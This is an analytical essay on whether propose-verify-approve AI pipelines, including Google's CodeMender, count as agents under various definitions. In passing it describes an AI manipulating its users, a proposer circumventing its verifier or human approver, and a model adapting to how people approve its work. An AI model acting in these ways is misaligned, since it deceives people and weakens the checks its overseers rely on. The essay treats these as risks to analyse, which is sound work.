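# Whether propose-verify-approve AI pipelines count as agents

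## What a propose-verify-approve pipeline is and why its status is disputed

A propose-verify-approve pipeline is a system in which an AI model generates candidate solutions to a problem, a fixed check rejects the ones that fail, and a person decides whether to use what remains. The design suits defensive work in which a wrong answer could do serious harm, such as repairing software, designing vaccines or changing network settings. People disagree about whether such a system is an agent or a tool. Researchers define "agent" in several competing ways, but roughly, an agent pursues goals by choosing actions, while a tool produces outputs for a person to use and does not itself pursue outcomes in the world. These pipelines resemble both, because the model may try thousands of ideas unsupervised, but none of them affects the outside world until a person approves it.

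### The three stages

The proposer is the AI component. It takes in a description of the problem and any relevant material, and produces candidates, such as a changed source file, a protein sequence, or a list of settings. Its developer can change it by retraining the model, and its operator by rewriting the instructions.

Each candidate then goes to the verifier, which returns a pass or a fail, often with a log of what went wrong. A verifier counts as fixed if nothing the proposer model outputs can change it, even if the people who run the pipeline can rewrite its tests. A fixed verifier can still pass a wrong candidate (a false acceptance), because it checks only what people thought to test.

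At the approval step, a named person sees the surviving candidate and its test results, then approves or rejects it. The organisation that owns the affected system chooses that person, and could remove the step without changing how the proposer and verifier run.

There is a practical case for having all three stages. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models of spring 2026 patch six serious software vulnerabilities under varying conditions. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models often added guard code that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place, which is the kind of error a skilled reviewer is there to catch. Stronger models have come out since, so the success rate is probably out of date.

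### The baseline pipeline and four variants

In an invented but ordinary case, a water utility runs a server that its technicians log in to remotely to monitor pumps and valves. A researcher reports that a malformed login request makes the server write past the end of a reserved block of memory, which an attacker can exploit to run their own commands. The utility gives the report and the relevant source code to a model, which writes ten candidate patches. The model has no memory of earlier jobs.

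The utility's engineers have already built a test bench that the model cannot edit. The bench compiles each patched program in a sandbox (an isolated environment), runs the server's ordinary functional tests and replays the attack. Three patches pass. An engineer reads them, approves one and installs it on the live server that night.

Four variants each change one feature of this baseline and leave the rest alone:

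- **More search.** The model writes a hundred thousand candidates instead of ten, against the same test bench.
- **Memory.** The system records which patches failed and which ones the engineer turned down, and the record shapes what it proposes next. Information that a system carries forward in this way is persistent state.
- **Self-chosen steps.** The utility asks only for a secure server. The system works out for itself that it first needs a map of the network, say, or a new diagnostic program. Intermediate aims of this kind are subgoals.
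- **Automatic installation.** Any patch that passes goes straight onto the live server. Changing something outside the system's own computation is actuation, and here it happens without the engineer.

Commercial products mix these features, which makes it hard to see which of them carries the weight when somebody calls the product an agent.

### CodeMender

The best-documented real pipeline of this type is CodeMender, a Google DeepMind system that finds and repairs security flaws in software. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes how it worked when Google announced it in October 2025.

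It first uses Google's Gemini Deep Think models to find the cause of a flaw, which may lie some way from the symptom. The models work with a debugger, a source-code browser and program-analysis tools, some of which examine code without running it while others observe it as it runs. Fuzzers feed a program malformed input until it crashes, and SMT solvers determine whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. In one case the crash report showed a memory overflow, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested XML elements while reading a file. The eventual patch changed only a few lines.

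CodeMender proposes patches for individual flaws and also rewrites code that nobody has yet reported as broken. Popa and Flynn had it annotate parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler would insert checks on memory bounds. An attacker had earlier used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner tapping anything. Popa and Flynn argue that the annotations would have made that flaw unexploitable.

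CodeMender then validates the patch automatically. Some checks are conventional, such as whether the code compiles and the tests pass. For others, Google uses a second language model as a judge, which compares the old code with the new and looks for changes in behaviour. When the judge reports a failure, the system revises the patch and tries again. Unlike the water utility's test bench, CodeMender's verifier is therefore partly a language model, which might accept a patch that only looks right, and it sends feedback to the proposer within a job.

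Only patches that pass validation reach a person. As of October 2025, Google's researchers reviewed every one before sending it to the relevant project. Over six months, open-source projects had accepted 72 of the fixes, some of them in programs of up to 4.5 million lines. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches validation or the reviewers rejected, so we know that the process can produce acceptable work but not how often the human reviewers were needed.

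Google calls CodeMender an "autonomous agent" in the same announcement that reports human review of every patch. Near the end, Google says it hopes to release CodeMender as "a tool that can be used by all software developers". I doubt anyone at Google saw a contradiction between these descriptions, and there may not be one.

The pipeline goes from bug report to finished patch without human intervention, so "autonomous" describes that part of the work. A person then decides what happens to the patch.

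Google has since turned CodeMender from a research project into a product, which it opened to cloud customers in preview on 21 July 2026 (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*). In a new step, CodeMender writes and runs an attack in the customer's sandbox to prove that a flaw is real before fixing it. The product was still in preview on 5 November, when *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported stronger isolation for these simulated attacks and new human checks on local file changes and commands.

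CodeMender's repair procedure is now close to the baseline. According to Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs*, CodeMender generates a candidate patch, applies it to a copy of the code in the sandbox, compiles the copy and runs the customer's tests, then repeats the attack to confirm that it no longer works. CodeMender's memory is also short. Google Cloud keeps session data for at most seven days so that customers can resume an interrupted scan, and does not store findings or patches long term, according to its *CodeMender overview*.

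Whether a person must still approve depends on the action. Google Cloud states on its product page, *Protect codebases at machine speed*, that CodeMender never commits a patch to a repository or pushes code to production by itself, and that a developer reviews every change first. CodeMender also asks before changing each file in the developer's own working copy, but one command-line option or one line in a settings file turns these prompts off. Customers can also run it in automated pipelines with no user present, where review before a commit seems to depend on how the customer has set up its own process.

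A second route runs through OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that has fuzzed open-source programs since 2016. In July, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz would send the crashes it finds and the relevant code directly to CodeMender, without anyone having to start the process. CodeMender explores several explanations for a crash in parallel and tests its fix in isolation, and the service attaches the result to the vulnerability report that the project's maintainers receive. Google's engineers review the patches first, but only "as a temporary measure during this beta phase". If Google drops that review, the only remaining human check will be the maintainers' decision to accept or ignore a patch.

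### Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and "tool AI"

The argument over tools and agents is older than any of these products. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The passage, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), begins with the example of Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking the user would serve.

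Karnofsky then wrote the difference out as two short procedures. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences of A and the main alternatives, while an agent executes A. Karnofsky thought that in practically all modern software, programmers could separate the calculation from what follows it and so could choose the tool version. He expected the same of artificial general intelligence, and thought a general system in tool mode would be "far more safe" than one running as an agent.

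By this test the baseline pipeline is a tool. The model and the test bench do the calculating, but an engineer decides whether to install the result, whereas an agent would execute it automatically. If an installation script replaced the engineer, the pipeline would become an agent, even though the model would be the same. On Karnofsky's account, being an agent is a property of the whole pipeline, and no amount of extra search in the first step would make it one.

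Karnofsky considered an objection that bears directly on CodeMender, which is that a system may need more data to score its options well, and collecting data is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool works with the data it is given, except perhaps for a short list of simple actions known to be safe. If it needs more data, it can recommend collecting it. People could stop reviewing particular steps as those steps proved reliable. Running a patch in a sandbox fits the exception for safe actions reasonably well, but writing a working attack and launching it there fits less well. Karnofsky gave no rule for deciding which actions belong on the list.

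Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, objected in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the phrase "just make suggestions" does not specify a design. A system that only displays plans still needs a model of the world, a representation of what the user wants, a search method and a way to explain the result, and each of these can fail in much the same way as it would in an agent.

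His first example was search. Karnofsky had sketched a program that loops through all possible actions, which no real planner can do. Anyone can count the moves in a given Rubik's Cube solution, but researchers took decades to establish that twenty moves are enough to solve any cube. A practical system therefore returns an answer shaped partly by its goal and partly by which answers its algorithm can easily reach. Similarly, the water utility's bench may evaluate all ten patches correctly, but the model's tendencies determine which patches it receives.

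Yudkowsky's more serious worry is about explanation. Suppose a system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People may have no way to check the prediction. If the designers respond by making the user's understanding part of the system's goal, the system begins to optimise the user. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide. The prediction was accurate, and it led the patient to end the disease at no cost.

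I think less of this carries over to a patching pipeline than Yudkowsky's examples suggest, because neither man was discussing a system with a separate verifier.

Karnofsky's tool scores options by its own predictions, whereas the utility can replay the attack to test whether the patch holds. A vaccine designer has a weaker check, because a laboratory test only approximates what will happen in patients. The manipulation problem also requires that the approver's reactions affect what the system produces. They don't affect the baseline proposer within its job, though its training may have rewarded it for pleasing human reviewers. In the variant with memory, they affect the output directly.

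The two also disagreed about where software was heading. Karnofsky thought people should expect tools by default. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without asking permission, as when computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Designers keep a person involved where the advice is worth the trouble, and more often it is not. Gwern later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools tend to turn into agents. CodeMender partly supports both sides. Google markets human review as a feature of the product, but it also includes a switch that turns off some of the prompts and describes one layer of review as temporary.

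Karnofsky might not have objected. In a comment under the reply, he proposed having a powerful system print its plan so that people could examine it and carry it out by other means, then automating more once the plans had proved reliably safe. Yudkowsky answered that a printed plan would be little help with AIXI, the idealised mathematical agent Karnofsky had used as his example, because nobody could tell what its internal representations referred to.

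Yudkowsky admitted that he had tried to work out precisely what people gain, and how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and that he had not got far. Anyone who calls such a pipeline a tool because one engineer approves its proposals needs that account.

### What depends on the answer

The classification affects safety cases, the structured arguments by which developers try to show that a system is safe enough to use. Karnofsky's argument is an informal safety case based on the claim that a tool has no aims of its own, so its users need to guard against mistakes but not deceit. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) likewise moved away from picturing advanced AI as a single goal-directed agent and towards AI services, and his later open agency model is even closer to the three-stage design. If the water utility's pipeline is a tool, its safety case can concentrate on false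 acceptances and the engineer's competence. If it is an agent, the utility must also show that the proposer is not circumventing the test bench or the engineer, which requires evidence about the model that no number of passed tests can provide.

The same question comes up in practice when an organization applies rules written for agents. In November, Pogorelec reported on several controls for agents, including a managed store for their credentials, identities that work across cloud services and a detector for conversations that stray from approved topics. A utility that adopts such controls has to decide whether they apply to its patch generator. The model needs a login on the live server if it installs its own patches, but it has no credentials to manage if it only passes text to a test bench.

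Some rules depend on whether AI wrote the code, so they apply to tools and agents alike. For example, many open-source projects have policies on AI-written contributions, and Kilian and Ingram state that Google withholds CodeMender's patches from projects that restrict such contributions. A rule that applies only to agents needs a test for agency. The vendor's label is not an adequate test, because Google calls CodeMender an agent whether or not a developer confirms every file it changes.

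## What definitions of agency say about the pipeline

Computer scientists, cognitive scientists and regulators have proposed tests for agency, and the water utility's pipeline passes some and fails others. Everyone agrees that the engineer who approves the patch is an agent, so the dispute is over whether the software, meaning the model and the test bench, is one too.

### Sensing, acting and having an agenda

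The best-known definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors.

Under Russell and Norvig's definition, the patch generator is an agent if its environment is whatever gives it text and takes text back, since it reads a bug report and writes a patch. A payroll program would also qualify, and *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) objects that every program would. If the environment is the live server, the generator is not an agent, because the engineer installs the patch and the generator has no effectors there. Russell and Norvig could accept both results, because they offered the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not for sorting the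 world into agents and non-agents. That is reasonable in a textbook, but it doesn't help a utility that has to decide whether a rule about agents applies to it.

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would exclude a payroll program. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in ways that affect what it senses later. A designer can supply the agenda, so software can have one. The payroll program doesn't qualify because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again, and because its output does not normally change its next input. A thermostat meets the definition, which they accepted as a risk of committing to any definition.

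The baseline fails Franklin and Graesser's definition for the same reasons as the payroll program. The model writes ten patches and stops, and its next job starts from a new report. An installed patch may change which bugs people report a year later, but that effect depends on the engineer. Under the definition, an agent needs nobody else to supply its input or to interpret and use its output.

Small differences in design or environment could change the verdict. Franklin and Graesser thought that a spell checker attached to a word processor is typically not an agent, but that one that corrects words as a person types might well be. CodeMender is closer to the second, since it revises a patch after a failed check and tries again. They also held that a system is an agent only with respect to some environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being one in the dark. CodeMender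 could then be an agent in its sandbox but not on the live system, which seems a fairer description than a single label for both.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents from programs differently, saying that a process executes a program while an agent pursues a goal. Foster's agents persist over time, decide for themselves when to act, work towards goals and operate in environments that nobody has fully modelled in advance. He thinks current systems are new because they make up a course of action as they go. He contrasts them with a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a specified state by following corrective steps that a developer wrote beforehand.

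The baseline is hard to place in this contrast because no developer wrote the patches, but the utility fixed the procedure that produces them. Foster describes a language model on its own as a stateless inference engine, so he would presumably not call the baseline an agent. The variant in which the system decides for itself that it needs a map of the network is much closer to his idea of an agent.

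### A definition drawn from living cells

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set a far higher bar. They define agency as an autonomous organisation that "adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and helps to sustain itself by doing so. They derive this definition from three conditions: the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual (individuality), be a source of activity and not merely be moved by outside forces (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that activity according to norms (normativity). They argue that even very simple models of early cells meet all three.

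The utility's software does not define itself as an individual. Engineers decided that it includes the model and the bench but not the live server, and they could have drawn the line elsewhere. Barandiaran and colleagues think most robots are in the same position, because people treat a robot as one thing when its parts are bolted together or when the whole does a job that somebody finds useful. They argue that if a system's identity always depended on an observer, the observer's identity would need a further observer, and so on without end, so something must eventually define itself as an individual.

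The software also does nothing to sustain itself. If all ten patches fail, the utility has a problem, but the model and the bench are unaffected. This is true of all four variants, including automatic installation. A program can wreck a live network without maintaining itself as a cell does, so the definition can't separate the pipelines that worry people from the ones that don't.

Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, adapted the account to software by combining it with an older one from Floridi and Sanders. Their conditions are interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. They dropped individuality, the condition that excluded artefacts. They count GitHub Copilot as agentic because it monitors a programmer's work and generates code as the work changes. They do not count an analytical tool that runs only when a person starts it and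 leaves that person in complete control of the outcome. Like Copilot, the baseline generates code, but a person starts it and decides what happens to the result.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the most exact test. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

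Their simplest example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is 0.675 + 0.025, or 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If *q* changes to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. A clockwork toy that always rolls right would do as well as the mouse before the change but worse afterwards.

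Kenton and colleagues turn this into an experimental procedure. They pair every variable in a causal model with a second variable, its mechanism, which sets how the first depends on its causes. Here *p* governs the mouse's position, *q* governs whether that position has cheese, and the mouse's decision rule governs its choice. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the rest fixed and records which others respond. If the decision rule responds to a change in an outcome's mechanism, and still responds when the experimenter stops that outcome from affecting anything else, the procedure labels the choice a decision and the outcome a utility, something the agent pursues for its own sake.

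For the patch generator, the equivalent experiment might be a new compiler that silently removes the kind of length check the model usually writes. A frozen model that nobody has told about the change will keep writing the check, so by this test it is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, once training has stopped. They also exclude the thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser count as an agent. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold.

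Language models make the test harder to apply. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed of a change, and are easy to inform in words. The utility can inform the model in words too, and adding a line about the new compiler to the prompt would probably produce different checks. But the model's mapping from prompts to patches would be the same as before. The model counts as an agent if the modeller treats the added line as information about a changed mechanism, but as a fixed rule if the modeller treats it as another observation.

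*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the broader criticism that Kenton and colleagues leave open what makes a variable a mechanism, so the same causal model can contain an agent when written with mechanisms and none when written without them. It also describes their algorithm as theoretical and not usable in practice. Kenton and colleagues accept part of this criticism, noting that whether a variable counts as a decision depends on which other variables the modeller includes.

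By this test, a system can be an agent even if a human can veto its decisions. In one case Kenton and colleagues analyze, a person can override each of a system's decisions, but the system still counts as an agent because its best decision rule depends on how the overriding works. A patch generator trained on engineers' approvals might learn to adapt its patches to how the engineers approve them, though the baseline generator could not learn this during deployment.

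### What an agent needs in order to be dangerous

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) defines agency by three properties a system must have before people could lose control of it, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to the system. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. An ordinary classifier trained to fit its data is not, although one that puts double weight on one class does have a preference.

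They count a system as agentic only if it has all three, and argue that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They add that goal-directedness needs a persistent state, because the choice of what to value is arbitrary and the system has to keep track of it.

They propose a "Scientist AI" instead. One part generates theories to explain a set of observations, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. It keeps no state between questions. Each question also has a single correct probability under the theories, so an ideally trained version could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A real version would only approximate this, and they treat the error as a research problem.

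The patch generator has much more freedom, because a vulnerability usually has many workable fixes and the model picks among them. Bengio and colleagues also think that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically give a language model some goal-directedness, and commercial models have generally had both. The baseline falls short of agency mainly because it can do so little. It passes text to a test bench and keeps no memory of the job. A safety case based on this account would therefore have to rest on the sandbox and the approval step, not on a claim that the model has no goals. Bengio and colleagues restrict both affordances and goal-directedness in their own design so that the system does not become an agent if one restriction fails, a backup that the baseline lacks.

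### Degrees of agency

Several researchers have given up on a yes-or-no answer. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between;
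- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained for a measurable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or it predicts far ahead.

The baseline is fairly high on underspecification, because the utility describes the bug and leaves the repair to the model. It is somewhat goal-directed. Its impact is indirect, and it hardly plans, since it writes each patch separately. Raising the number of patches from ten to a hundred thousand changes none of this. But installing patches automatically makes the impact direct, and letting the model choose its own steps requires more planning.

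Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy. They describe many factory robots as autonomous without agency, because the robots run for long periods without an operator but act only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Much of CodeMender's work inside its sandbox fits that description, so Google may be right to call it autonomous but wrong to call it an agent. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from the people who build and run it.

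*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, uses these four properties as loose working criteria and does not choose among the older definitions. These criteria were enough to produce a useful count, in which only 19.4 per cent of the systems disclosed a formal safety policy.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates each system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy depends on how much the system can change and on its environment, which can be simulated, physical or "mediated". In a mediated environment, the system affects the real world only through people who interpret its output, decide on it or carry it out. The propose-verify-approve pipeline operates in a mediated environment.

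On their matrix, a system with limited powers scores 1 for efficacy in a simulated environment, 2 in a mediated one and 3 in a physical one. Human approval therefore lowers the score by only one point. A system scores 0 only if it can do nothing but observe.

The baseline would plausibly score 1 for autonomy, because it automates a single task, 2 for efficacy, and 1 or 2 for goal complexity and generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for autonomy and efficacy and a 3 for goal complexity and generality. They give a Waymo self-driving car a 2 for generality and a 4 for the other three. The utility's software is near the bottom of the scale but still on it. Automatic installation is harder to score for efficacy, because a live server is neither a simulation nor a tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a 3 for efficacy when it could use tools and operate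 other software, which suggests a similar score here.

The utility cannot tell from a profile whether a rule for "agents" covers it, since somebody still has to choose a cut-off. But a regulator could write the rule in terms of the levels, without using the word "agent". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest something similar when they propose periodic review for systems with restricted autonomy and continuous monitoring for highly autonomous ones.

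### Official definitions and a diluted word

Official bodies have mostly kept the word "agent", but they use it with different meanings. In February 2026 the OECD, which also maintains a widely used definition of an AI system, published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a survey of the features that existing definitions cite most often. The OECD's summary of the survey, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI". AI agents perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it for longer with little supervision. A system could therefore fall under either term. CodeMender, in which one language model judges another's patches, might be agentic AI if each model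 counts as an agent.

In August, Romain Darous of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, reported in *Agentic AI* (2026) that the OECD had found around ten proposed definitions, none universally accepted. Darous also compared the wording that European institutions use, and whether the baseline counts as an agent depends on the institution. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes an agent as software or a system that carries out tasks with varying sophistication and autonomy. That description covers the baseline and much ordinary software. The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, includes any AI system that uses language models to achieve objectives, which also covers the baseline.

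The European Commission's definition requires actions that may interact with or influence the environment, such as function calls. The patch generator makes no function calls, though someone could argue that sending a patch to the bench is an action. Inria, the French research institute for computing, stresses autonomy in acting rather than in getting information, so the baseline falls outside its definition. Darous takes a similar position, tying agentic properties to the ability to change the state of the environment.

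Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, thinks this confusion is already causing harm. Her example is two papers from the same AI conference. One uses "agents" to mean language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other uses it to mean systems that learn hide-and-seek by trial and error. As a result, benchmarks for agents measure different things under the same name, and policymakers may adopt whichever definition is easiest to find. Bent quotes Wooldridge and Jennings, who warned as early as 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

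Bent proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must measurably and persistently alter its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a picture of its environment between interactions. The baseline fails all three because it alters nothing outside the sandbox, works towards a fixed target in a single step, and remembers nothing. A robot vacuum cleaner with a stored map passes. She acknowledges the objection that strict boundaries could exclude useful research, and she grades the systems that qualify on five further dimensions. The utility could at least get an answer from her requirements, but the answer would be the same if the patch generator were far more capable, provided it stayed memoryless and confined.

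### Which system is the candidate?

An agent needs a goal, knowledge of its situation, a way of choosing a plan and the means to carry it out. One person usually has all four, but organisations often divide them, as when a client wants a house, an architect designs it and a builder builds it. Some writers on AI call this decomposed agency. In the baseline, the utility has the goal, the model plans and the engineer installs. Knowledge of the situation is split among the bug report, the source code and whatever the engineer knows about the live server.

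A planner can serve a goal without sharing it, just as a chess coach can find the best move for either side. This is the pipeline's appeal, but training may give the planner preferences of its own, which would show up in its plans.

The result of the compiler experiment depends on which parts count as "the system". The model on its own writes the same patches after the change. If the system also includes the bench, and the bench uses the new compiler, patches that relied on the missing length check fail when the bench replays the attack, and different patches pass. The engineer then receives different patches because the patches' effects have changed. By Kenton and colleagues' test, there is a reasonable case that the model and bench together are an agent, at least with respect to results on the bench, even though the model has not adapted. One might object that selecting the patches that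 pass a test is too limited a form of adaptation, which is a question about selection and control.

Suppose instead that the utility changes the compiler on the live server but forgets to update the bench. The same patches get through as before, the attack still works on the live server, and the software does not respond. An engineer who hears about it will reject the next patch of that kind or have the bench rebuilt. The pipeline including its people therefore adapts and counts as an agent, while the software alone does not, even though the model is the same in every case.

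Kenton and colleagues also extend the boundary to include whoever made the system. A thermostat's designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room instead of warming it, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent by their test. They think it is often right to include the design process when trying to detect goal-directed behaviour, because simple systems get much of their direction from the process that created them. For the utility, the rewards the vendor used in training are therefore relevant evidence, even if the frozen model fails the test.

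Analysing the parts separately can also hide an aim that they have jointly. Kenton and colleagues show this with a common design in reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses whatever a critic rates highly and the critic is trained to predict rewards accurately. Analysts who leave the actor out as a mere mechanism will wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the reward, but they will find that incentive if they treat the two as one agent. Describing the pipeline as a model that only writes text and a bench that only returns pass or fail could mislead in the same way.

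Adding parts to a system designed not to be an agent can turn it into one. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn their Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having ordinary code carry out the answers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise expect a single model's agentic profile to vary greatly with its environment and tools.

With the boundary at its widest, even the strictest definition might count the utility and its staff together as an agent, though it excludes the software alone. Tomczyk (2025) argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that theories based on intention cannot show that groups and human-machine systems are autonomous agents, but that the tradition of Barandiaran and colleagues can. However, a utility that used no AI might qualify too, so this would tell us little about the AI. For a rule about AI agents, it makes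 more sense to look at everything that runs between one human decision and the next. In the baseline that is the model and the bench, and with automatic installation it also includes the live server.

Among these definitions, search power has a clear role only in Kenton and colleagues' test, where a larger pool of candidates gives the bench more to choose from when conditions change. The table gives each definition's verdict on the baseline software and shows which of the four disputed features (search power, persistent state, self-chosen subgoals and actuation) could change it.

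| Definition | Is the baseline software an agent? | Disputed features it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes, if exchanging text counts as sensing and acting | None, or actuation if the environment is the live server |
| Franklin and Graesser | No | Actuation, together with continuous running |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No, and neither is any variant | None |
| Kenton and colleagues | The model alone is not; with the bench, arguably yes | Search power and persistent state, as ways of adapting |
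| Bengio and colleagues | No, mainly because it can do so little | Actuation and persistent state |
| Chan and colleagues | To a low degree | Actuation and subgoals |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | To a low degree | Actuation and subgoals |
| Bent | No | Actuation, persistent state and subgoals |
| Foster | No | Persistent state and subgoals |
| Official wordings compared by Darous | Yes for the AEPD and ICO, unclear for the Commission, no for Inria | Actuation, for the Commission and Inria |

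## Whether searching hard against a verifier makes a system an agent

In the first variant of the water utility's pipeline, the model writes a hundred thousand patches instead of ten, and everything else stays the same. A search that large can look purposeful, and the winning patch may be one no engineer would have thought of. Whether the search makes the software an agent depends on what kind of optimization it is.

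### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (2019), by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process can build any candidate in its search space and get direct feedback on how good it is, though this may take a lot of resources. It tries candidates one after another and eventually outputs one. Trying one candidate does not change how good the others are, and only the final output counts. Demski's example is simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a solution and mostly keeps the improvements.

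His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. The missile reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it flies only one path, so it cannot try ten and keep the best. It gets full feedback only when it is too late to use, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

The two also differ in how easily an observer can measure them. An observer can judge a selection process by comparing its output with a randomly chosen candidate. The missile's alternatives are paths it never flew, so the observer has to decide which of them count. The observer may also have to guess the goal, because a controller need not contain an explicit statement of it.

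The baseline pipeline has all the features of selection. The model can write any patch, the bench tests each one, and a crash in the sandbox doesn't affect the other nine. Demski describes a filter as the most basic form of selection, limited because it runs only once. The test bench is such a filter, however many patches it tests. CodeMender's loop of testing and revising is a more powerful form of selection. Control begins when the engineer installs one patch on the live server. If that patch breaks the login, the technicians lose access to the pumps that night, and nobody can go back and try a different one.

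Demski looked for a single feature that would separate selection from control in every case and could not find one. In the multi-armed bandit problem, for example, a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown but fixed odds. No pull changes the odds of later pulls, which resembles selection, but Demski counts the problem as control because the gambler keeps every win and loss. A utility that tested its patches by installing them on live servers one after another would be in the gambler's position, even if the patches were the same ones it now sends to the bench.

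He ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two types of system. The pipeline can be analysed both ways, since internally it searches over candidate patches but it gets only one attempt on the live server. A patch that the search selects can still fail there, because the bench is only a model of the server.

### Control inside the search

Suppose each run of the test bench takes ten minutes. A hundred thousand runs on one machine would take nearly two years, so the utility would want a system that reads the log of each failure and uses it to choose the next patch.

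Demski points out that choosing which candidate to test next is itself control. Each test uses computing time that the system cannot get back, and the system must find a good candidate quickly. Some search algorithms also model where good candidates are likely to be. When each test takes enough computing time, it can be worth planning tests around what they would reveal.

"Search power" therefore covers both drawing more samples and using earlier results to choose the next one. Drawing more independent samples adds no control, because no patch depends on how the earlier ones did. Using earlier results does add some, with the test logs as the sensors and the next patch as the action. (A decision to map the network first would go further, because it adds a new task.) How much control a search needs depends largely on how many tests the system can run. A system with almost unlimited tests can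 try everything, while one that cannot test at all has to get the answer right the first time, which Demski regards as pure control. A vaccine designer limited to a dozen animal trials is much closer to having no tests than a patch generator is.

Demski later combined the two ideas in a comment under *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), where he wrote that he used to define an agent as "both a searcher and a controller", meaning something that uses an internal search to accomplish an external control task. A chess program fits this definition well because it examines many moves internally but plays a single game in which every move counts. A thermostat doesn't fit because it controls without searching, and neither does the baseline, because it controls nothing outside itself when it searches.

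A pipeline that chose its next patch from the logs would do both. But its control task is to run an efficient search, so it meets the definition only if the test bench counts as external. Russell and Norvig's definition raised the same question about where the environment begins.

Demski added that his old definition might be too restrictive. His posts suggest why by giving several examples of things that steer effectively without searching. One is a plant, which achieves complicated goals with no apparent internal representation of a target. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he argues that two systems that steer equally well towards a bad objective are equally concerning, even if one searches and the other has memorised its strategies. He describes a continuum from brute-force search, through heuristics and calculus, to lookup tables, and declines to set a cutoff.

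The relaxed definition covers more controllers, but not a system that only searches. Demski also excludes a "totally myopic" question-answering system, on the grounds that it is not steering the world in any particular direction, even if it is misaligned. He had not settled on what total myopia means. Still, writing more patches does not by itself make the first variant an agent under either version of the definition.

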